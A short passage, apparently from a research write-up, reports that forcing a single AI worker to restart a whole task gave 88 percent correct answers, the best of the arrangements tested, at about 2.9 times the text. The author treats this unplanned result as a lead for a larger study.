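Repeating the whole job is sometimes an alternative to dividing it further. When Santos forced the single worker to abandon its first attempt and start again, the worker got 88 percent of the answers right, more than any divided arrangement, but used about 2.9 times as much text. Santos had not planned to test this and treats it as a lead for a larger study.
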